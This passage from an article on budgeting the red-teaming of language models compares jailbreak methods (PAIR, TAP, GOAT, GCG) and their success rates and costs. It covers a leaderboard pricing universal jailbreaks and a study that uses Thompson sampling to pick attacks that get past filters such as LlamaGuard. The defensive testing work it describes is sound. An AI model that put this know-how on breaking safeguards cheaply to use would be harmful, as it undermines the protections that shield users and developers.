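| Zephyr 7B | 60% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

The undiscounted rates are the more useful result. PAIR made up to 20 times as many target calls as PAP and did about as well on two of the models. With only 100 goals, its six-point lead on Mistral could easily be due to chance. PAP's static, model-written prompts were clearly more efficient in this test.

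PAIR may have been unusually weak here. Its inventors reported 88% success against Vicuna with a different attacker, judge and budget. Menon and Cheng used Gemma 4 12B as the attacker and didn't calibrate their judge against human labels. They also left out requests for which PAP repeatedly produced an empty rewrite, apparently one for Vicuna and three for Zephyr.

The discounted scores add nothing to this comparison. Each PAIR score is exactly 0.8 times the raw success rate, so every success must have received the full discount. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments. In their setup, a prompt that worked at step 2 therefore scores the same as one that worked at step 20.

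The discount depends only on the share of the step limit that an attack used. PAIR's discount is larger than GCG's because PAIR used the whole limit, whereas Menon and Cheng counted GCG's steps only up to its best attempt. They suggest that the larger discount probably reflects PAIR's higher cost per iteration, but the formula doesn't include that cost.

A version that recorded the first success would be more informative, but it would still have two problems. First, PAIR's limit is 20 steps and GCG's is 250, so if each attack has its own N, as the full discounts for PAIR imply, ten of PAIR's steps are penalized about as much as 125 of GCG's. Second, the penalty is mild. An attack that succeeds on 60% of goals after using its whole budget still scores higher than one that succeeds on 47% at the first attempt, whether the budget was 20 calls or 2,000. Reporting the success rate and the number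 of calls separately avoids both problems and doesn't require choosing c.

### The price of breaking a model

An evaluation can also report cost as its result. In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that estimates how many dollars an attacker would need to break each model's safeguards. To build it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

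An attack counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues began with eight requests per domain. They tested an attack on 24 new requests only if it worked on at least half of the first eight, and on the full set of 72 only if it worked on at least half of those 24.

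| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Each average is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures don't include the work of building the toolkit. There is no equivalent price for the expert's attacks, which were far more likely to succeed but needed a skilled person.

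*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, presents $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain. The technical results don't support that, because an attack needs to work in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

#### One model, several prices

Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost in a second way, for an attacker who wants a single reliable jailbreak and stops after finding it:

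cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

In the calculation, near-copies of one attack count for less than different attacks. The attacker must also confirm each promising candidate on 103 requests, to be reasonably sure that it works at least 75% of the time. To avoid testing every candidate that many times, the attacker first screens each one on eight requests. If one candidate in ten passes, the average falls from 103 requests per candidate to 17.5.

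The estimated price depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the estimate is $24 in the announcement, $206 in the second calculation, and $954 in the same calculation without the cheap screen. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the leaderboard is better evidence of which model is harder to break than of how much it costs to break one.

The price of finding a universal jailbreak also depends on what the developer charges for the model. If a company doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would appear twice as hard to break. This effect is small in the comparison between Grok and Gemini. The random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, and Gemini's tests cost about 1.4 times as much. Together, these differences explain why the price is nearly five times as high for Gemini.

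The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound, because no attack succeeded. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind, finding one this way would cost at least $14,200. The figure is also $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini, even though the four models don't cost the same to use, so it can't show which of the unbroken models is stronger.

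These models may still fail on some requests. Franco's TAP attack succeeded on 5.0% of individual requests to Fable 5, which is consistent with the earlier result because a universal jailbreak has to work on 75% of the requests in a domain. In a check against human labels, Timm and colleagues' automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, so some of their prices may be too high.

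#### How much resistance is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than to prevent every failure. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers measure a lock or a cipher by the effort needed to break it. On this view, a defence that raises the cost of an attack from $58 to $14,000 has some value even if the attack still works.

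Nasr and colleagues set a stricter test, asking only whether a defence could hold against a well-resourced attacker. A defence isn't secure by this standard if it falls to an attack that people have the resources to run, even if it stopped every attack that required fewer resources.

The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because these attacks are so cheap that a defence they break is weak by either standard. Nasr and colleagues' search on AgentDojo could make up to 800 queries per case. At the prices in the dollar example, 800 steps with an attacker, a target and a judge would cost about $11. The bill could be several times higher if the attacker reread a long history or the target had to carry out a long task, but it would still be much less than a thief might gain from controlling someone's email.

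People can disagree about whether a model that costs $14,000 to break is resistant enough, because the answer depends on who might attack it and what they would gain. That sum would deter a bored teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone who paid it could share a universal jailbreak with thousands of others.

The estimated price of a jailbreak also depends on the search method used to find it. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. It acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. An attacker can use whichever method is cheapest, so if an adaptive search could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 for $2,000, the true price would be $2,000, even if the static search had spent more.

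## Dividing a testing budget between the two

Makers of testing tools already decide how much adaptive testing a user gets by default. Some turn off the most demanding probes, while others run them until they reach a spending limit.

### What testing tools run by default

Unless the user chooses otherwise, garak runs only the probes that its maintainers have marked as active. garak's documentation gives these settings for the saved TAP prompts and the main adaptive probes:

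| Probe | Attacker model | Importance tier | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPCached | None | 2 | Yes |
| atkgen | A small GPT-2 model | 2 | Yes |
| TAP and PAIR | Ministral 8B | 2 | No |
| GOAT | Qwen3-4B | 1 | No |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | No |
| Agent Breaker | gpt-oss-120b | 3 | No |

NVIDIA lists 0.18.0 as the current release of garak. Defaults can change between releases, so users should run `garak --list_probes`, which marks the inactive probes in their copy.

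GOAT is probably off mainly because somebody has to supply and run another model. The atkgen probe mostly avoids this obstacle because its attacker is so small. The number of calls is probably a lesser obstacle. By default, garak's version of GOAT picks only five of JailbreakBench's 100 goals and allows at most five turns on each, while a whole default scan can take 80,000 or more requests, according to garak's guide to faster runs.

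GOAT is off by default in garak, but it is in the top tier, where garak's maintainers suggest alerting a security team about poor results. Running it with its default five goals gives only a rough estimate of the attack's success rate. Even if the attack failed on all five, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. *Writing a Probe*, garak's guide for contributors, gives 30 prompts as a reasonable minimum. It also advises contributors to be sparing, because each new probe adds to the time and money users spend on every run.

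NVIDIA made a similar choice for Auditor, a service that runs garak. According to *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the default test makes about 79,070 requests. The test includes atkgen and saved prompts from three automated attacks (TAP, GCG and AutoDAN).

Static testing on this scale isn't especially cheap. If each reply cost as much as the shop assistant's, 80,000 replies would cost $304, before the cost of judging them. Collecting fewer than five replies per prompt would reduce the cost, but garak's maintainers recommend at least two, to avoid missing intermittent failures. If a prompt works one time in five, five replies have a 67% chance of exposing the failure and two have a 36% chance.

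Promptfoo, another testing toolkit, takes a different approach and recommends three strategies that use an attacker model. By default, these stop when they succeed or reach a token limit. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* rates each strategy by cost and by how much it raises the attack success rate:

| Strategy | Cost | "ASR Increase" |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates and most text encodings | Low | 20–30% |
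| Replaying past failures | Low | 50–70% |
| Combined jailbreak techniques | Medium | 60–80% |
| Iterative refinement or tree search | High | 60–80% |
| Crescendo or GOAT | High | 70–90% |
| Simulated mischievous user | High | 10–20% |
| GCG | High | 0–10% |

These are the maker's own ratings, and the guide doesn't explain their basis. The column heading has an asterisk but no matching note, and the guide doesn't specify the targets, the judge or the starting success rates. The unit is also unclear, because if a target already fails on 40% of goals, its failure rate can't rise by 80 percentage points.

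Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends first running the prompts without any attack. If the "success" rate is high, the test is measuring bad labels or an unsuitable scoring rule. A tester could use the same check to find a particular product's starting rate, then measure how much attacks increase it instead of relying on the ratings.

Giskard, which sells a testing platform, lets customers choose how much to spend on an adaptive audit. Its *Release Notes* (2026) describe a November update with two sizes, Light and Full. For customers who pay with credits, the platform shows the estimated cost beforehand and won't start an audit if that cost exceeds their balance.

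### Learning which attacks to try first

A tester can also learn from a target's replies without using a model to write new attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) tests ways of choosing among 30 existing attacks from Jailbreak Foundry. Trying every attack on each of JailbreakBench's 100 goals would take 3,000 attempts, so the experimenters allowed at most five tries per goal and stopped at the first success.

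They had already measured each attack's success rate on 50 other requests. They compared four ways to decide the order:

1. Fixed order: start with the attack that has the best past success rate.
2. Model ranking: ask GPT-4o to rank the attacks for each goal, using their past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
3. Running tally: start with the past success rates and update them after each goal.
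4. Model ranking plus tally: adjust GPT-4o's ranking with a count of each attack's successes and failures so far.

The order never changes partway through a goal. A failure on one goal can affect only the order for later goals.

The running tally uses a statistical rule named Thompson sampling. For an attack with past success rate p, the software stores two numbers:

α = 5p + 1

β = 5(1 − p) + 1

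It keeps two values for each attack, α and β, and adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure. Before each goal, it draws a random number for each attack from a beta distribution with that attack's α and β, then tries the attacks with the highest draws first. An attack's average draw is α/(α + β).

Suppose attack A worked 60% of the time in the past and attack B worked 20% of the time. Their average draws start at 0.57 and 0.29. If A then fails three times and B succeeds twice, the averages become 0.40 and 0.44, so B is slightly more likely to go first. The random draws also sometimes put less promising attacks first, in case the past results were misleading.

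The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, alone and with the LlamaGuard filter.

| Order | First try | Within five tries | First try, with filter | Within five tries, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 36% | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Model ranking | 39% | 79% | 5% | 28% |
| Running tally | 43% | 78% | 5% | 25% |
| Model ranking plus tally | 44% | 80% | 14% | 35% |

Without the filter, the tally raised first-try success by seven points and cut attack tokens per goal from 3,535 to 2,426, with no extra model calls. Adding GPT-4o raised first-try success by less than one more point and didn't reduce attack tokens further.

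GPT-4o's rankings used about 11,900 tokens per goal. About 90% of the input was cached, but even if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the rankings would cost as much as about 2,300 full-price tokens. That is roughly twice the 1,100 attack tokens they saved compared with the fixed order.

The tally had lower first-try success than the fixed order on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (86% against 92%) and Gemma-4-26B (50% against 59%). The old ranking already worked well on those models, and the random draws sometimes put a weaker attack first. With only 100 goals, the seven-point gain on GPT-5.2 could be partly luck.

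Each "try" runs a whole attack method, which may involve more than one call, so five tries aren't necessarily five steps.

#### What changed when the experimenters added a filter

Adding LlamaGuard cut the fixed order's success within five tries from 77% to 19%. A developer who saw only those figures would overestimate the filter, because the best adaptive order still succeeded on 35% of goals. About 16 points of the 58-point fall therefore came from trying the wrong attacks. With the filter on, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the most effective.

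GPT-4o was better value here. Compared with the fixed order, combining its ranking with the tally nearly doubled the success rate and saved about 2,600 attack tokens per goal. That saving slightly exceeded the cost of the rankings, again assuming a 90% discount on cached tokens.

Some of GPT-4o's benefit didn't depend on feedback. In further tests against Backtranslation, a defence that uses the model's reply to infer what the user really wanted, the fixed order's first-try success rate was 12%. GPT-4o's ranking raised it to 31% without using any earlier replies, compared with 25% for the tally.

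The tally was most useful when there were no past success rates to start from. Against GPT-5.2 without a filter, a random order succeeded on 19% of goals within five tries. A tally that started without past success rates reached 64%, and the version that also used GPT-4o reached 61%.

Learning from replies can add very little to the cost of testing, because counting successes and failures requires no model calls. Using an attacker model costs more. But a tally only helps testers choose among existing attacks, so finding a new one still requires a person or an attacker model.

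An attack order that adapts to earlier results is also less suitable for comparing two versions of a target, because each version may face different attacks. In the scheduling study, changing the order of the goals alone moved the tally's five-try success rate by two to eight percentage points.

### When to run each kind of probe

A practical routine is to run a static catalogue after every change and save adaptive runs for releases and new defences. This suggestion is based on what each type of probe costs and can detect, since none of these studies compared whole testing schedules.

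The catalogue suits frequent checks because it is quick and repeatable. If someone rewrites a sentence in the shop assistant's system prompt, the developer can rerun the catalogue and see within minutes whether any old failures have returned. Adaptive runs vary from one to the next, which could hide the effect of such a small change.

A full default garak scan may be too large to run after every edit, so the team could run a smaller catalogue each time and the full scan weekly or monthly.

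Adaptive runs are more valuable before a release, when the team needs to look for failures that the catalogue misses. They are also worth running after the team adds a defence. If the developers adjusted the defence until it stopped the saved prompts, those prompts can't show how it handles different wording. A defence can also change which attacks work best, as the LlamaGuard result shows.

An adaptive run is also worthwhile when the application gains a new ability. If the shop assistant can now issue refunds, last month's catalogue probably contains no attempts to obtain a fraudulent refund. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends testing an application with its real tools, because some failures can't appear without them.

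Microsoft recommends automated tests when a team chooses a model, upgrades or retrains it, and prepares a release, followed by scheduled tests after release. Microsoft doesn't specify which stages need adaptive attacks. The scheduled tests are useful even if the team hasn't changed anything, because the company hosting the model may have updated it.

Microsoft also advises teams to have human experts study the problems that automated tests find. An expert may notice that several apparently different attacks exploit the same weakness, or that a seemingly serious failure is harmless in the product being tested.

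### Saving adaptive findings as static tests

Once an adaptive attack has found a failure, the team can save the successful input and replay it after each change instead of paying to run the attacker model again. For a conversation, the record needs all the attacker's messages in order, along with the system prompt, any text the target read from tools, the target's settings and the judge's rule. A person should first confirm that the reply was a failure, or the team may spend months testing for something the judge mislabeled.

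Several tools support this kind of reuse. Promptfoo can add past failures to later tests automatically. Giskard's adaptive audits produce a dataset of attack scenarios for later evaluations. Its September 2026 release can replay a conversation with fixed user messages and check the target after each turn, which helps the tester see where a replay stops making sense.

Strands Agents advises users to rerun successful attacks after a repair and treat a case that no longer succeeds as verification. One clean replay is weak verification, though, because an attack may not work every time even on an unrepaired target. Suppose a particular prompt works two times in three, about the average when Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same model. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

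one replay: 1/3, or 33%

three replays: (1/3)³, or about 4%

The tester should replay each successful attack several times before the repair to estimate how often it works, then use that rate to decide how many replays are needed afterwards.

#### What the saved prompts lose after a repair

A saved prompt becomes much less informative once developers have repaired the weakness it exploits. It can still show whether that weakness has returned, but a pass is no longer good evidence of how the target would handle a new attack, because the developers may have blocked one phrase and left a close paraphrase working. Promptfoo's rating of 50–70% for replaying past failures can't stay accurate for long if the team repairs what it finds.

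Repaired prompts can also distort the overall score. Suppose a catalogue has 500 prompts and the target fails on 20 of them, a rate of 4%. The team adds 100 prompts from adaptive attacks that all succeeded. The failure rate rises to 20%, then falls to 3.3% once the team repairs those 100 failures. The target still fails on the same 20 prompts, so the drop from 4% to 3.3% isn't an improvement. Reporting the two sets separately avoids this problem.

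To test whether a repair works more broadly, the tester can collect several different successful prompts for the same goal and show the developers only half of them. If the repaired target resists the prompts the developers saw but fails on the others, the repair was too narrow. If it resists both halves, that is better evidence of a broad repair, but the team should still run a new adaptive attack on that goal, because both halves came from attacks on the old version.

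A saved collection of attacks loses more of its usefulness when the underlying model is replaced, since few of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed worked on other models. If every saved attack fails after such a switch, that may mean only that the attacks suited the old model, so this is another good time for an adaptive run.

### A worked monthly budget

Suppose the online shop has $600 a month for testing. Its developers make 40 changes, prepare one release and add one new filter. Model prices and call sizes are the same as in the earlier dollar example, so the 500-prompt catalogue costs $4.15 to run.

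The adaptive test covers 100 goals with up to 20 steps each. It costs about $42 if attacks succeed on 10% of the goals, but the shop should reserve the maximum of $45.60 in case none succeed. The team runs the test twice before the release and twice after adding the filter, because a single adaptive run can mislead.

The shop also replays each of its 30 saved findings, all single messages, three times after every change. It expects about ten apparent successes from each adaptive run, and a person who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes reading each one.

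| Use | Number | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue after every change | 40 runs | $4.15 | $166.00 |
| Saved findings after every change | 40 runs | $0.747 | $29.88 |
| Adaptive tests | 4 runs | Up to $45.60 | $182.40 |
| Reading apparent successes | 40 replies | $5.00 | $200.00 |
| Reserve for retesting repairs | | | $21.72 |
| Total | | | $600.00 |

The reserve is enough to attack 47 goals again at up to about 46 cents each, so the team can retest the goals affected by a repair without repeating the whole adaptive run.

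Human review takes a third of the budget, more than all four adaptive runs combined. A budget that covered only model calls would leave nobody to check whether the attacks counted as successful had really worked.

Running the adaptive test after every change would cost up to $1,824 in model calls alone, three times the whole budget. Spending the adaptive money on the catalogue instead would pay for about 43 more runs of the same 500 prompts. Those runs could reveal some intermittent failures, but not a weakness that none of the prompts tests.

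The right division depends partly on how often the product changes. With 200 changes a month, running the full catalogue after each one would cost $830. The team could instead run 50 of the prompts after each change and the full catalogue once a night, for about $208 in a 30-day month. The smaller test would miss more failures during the day, but the nightly run would catch those the full catalogue can detect.

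The shop should also adjust the split based on results. If the adaptive attacks find almost nothing, it can spend some of the money set aside for reading on a stronger attacker. An attacker that costs four times as much would raise the maximum cost of a run from $45.60 to $132.60. If the adaptive attacks keep finding failures that the saved prompts miss, the shop should spend more on reading and repairs before paying for more attacks.
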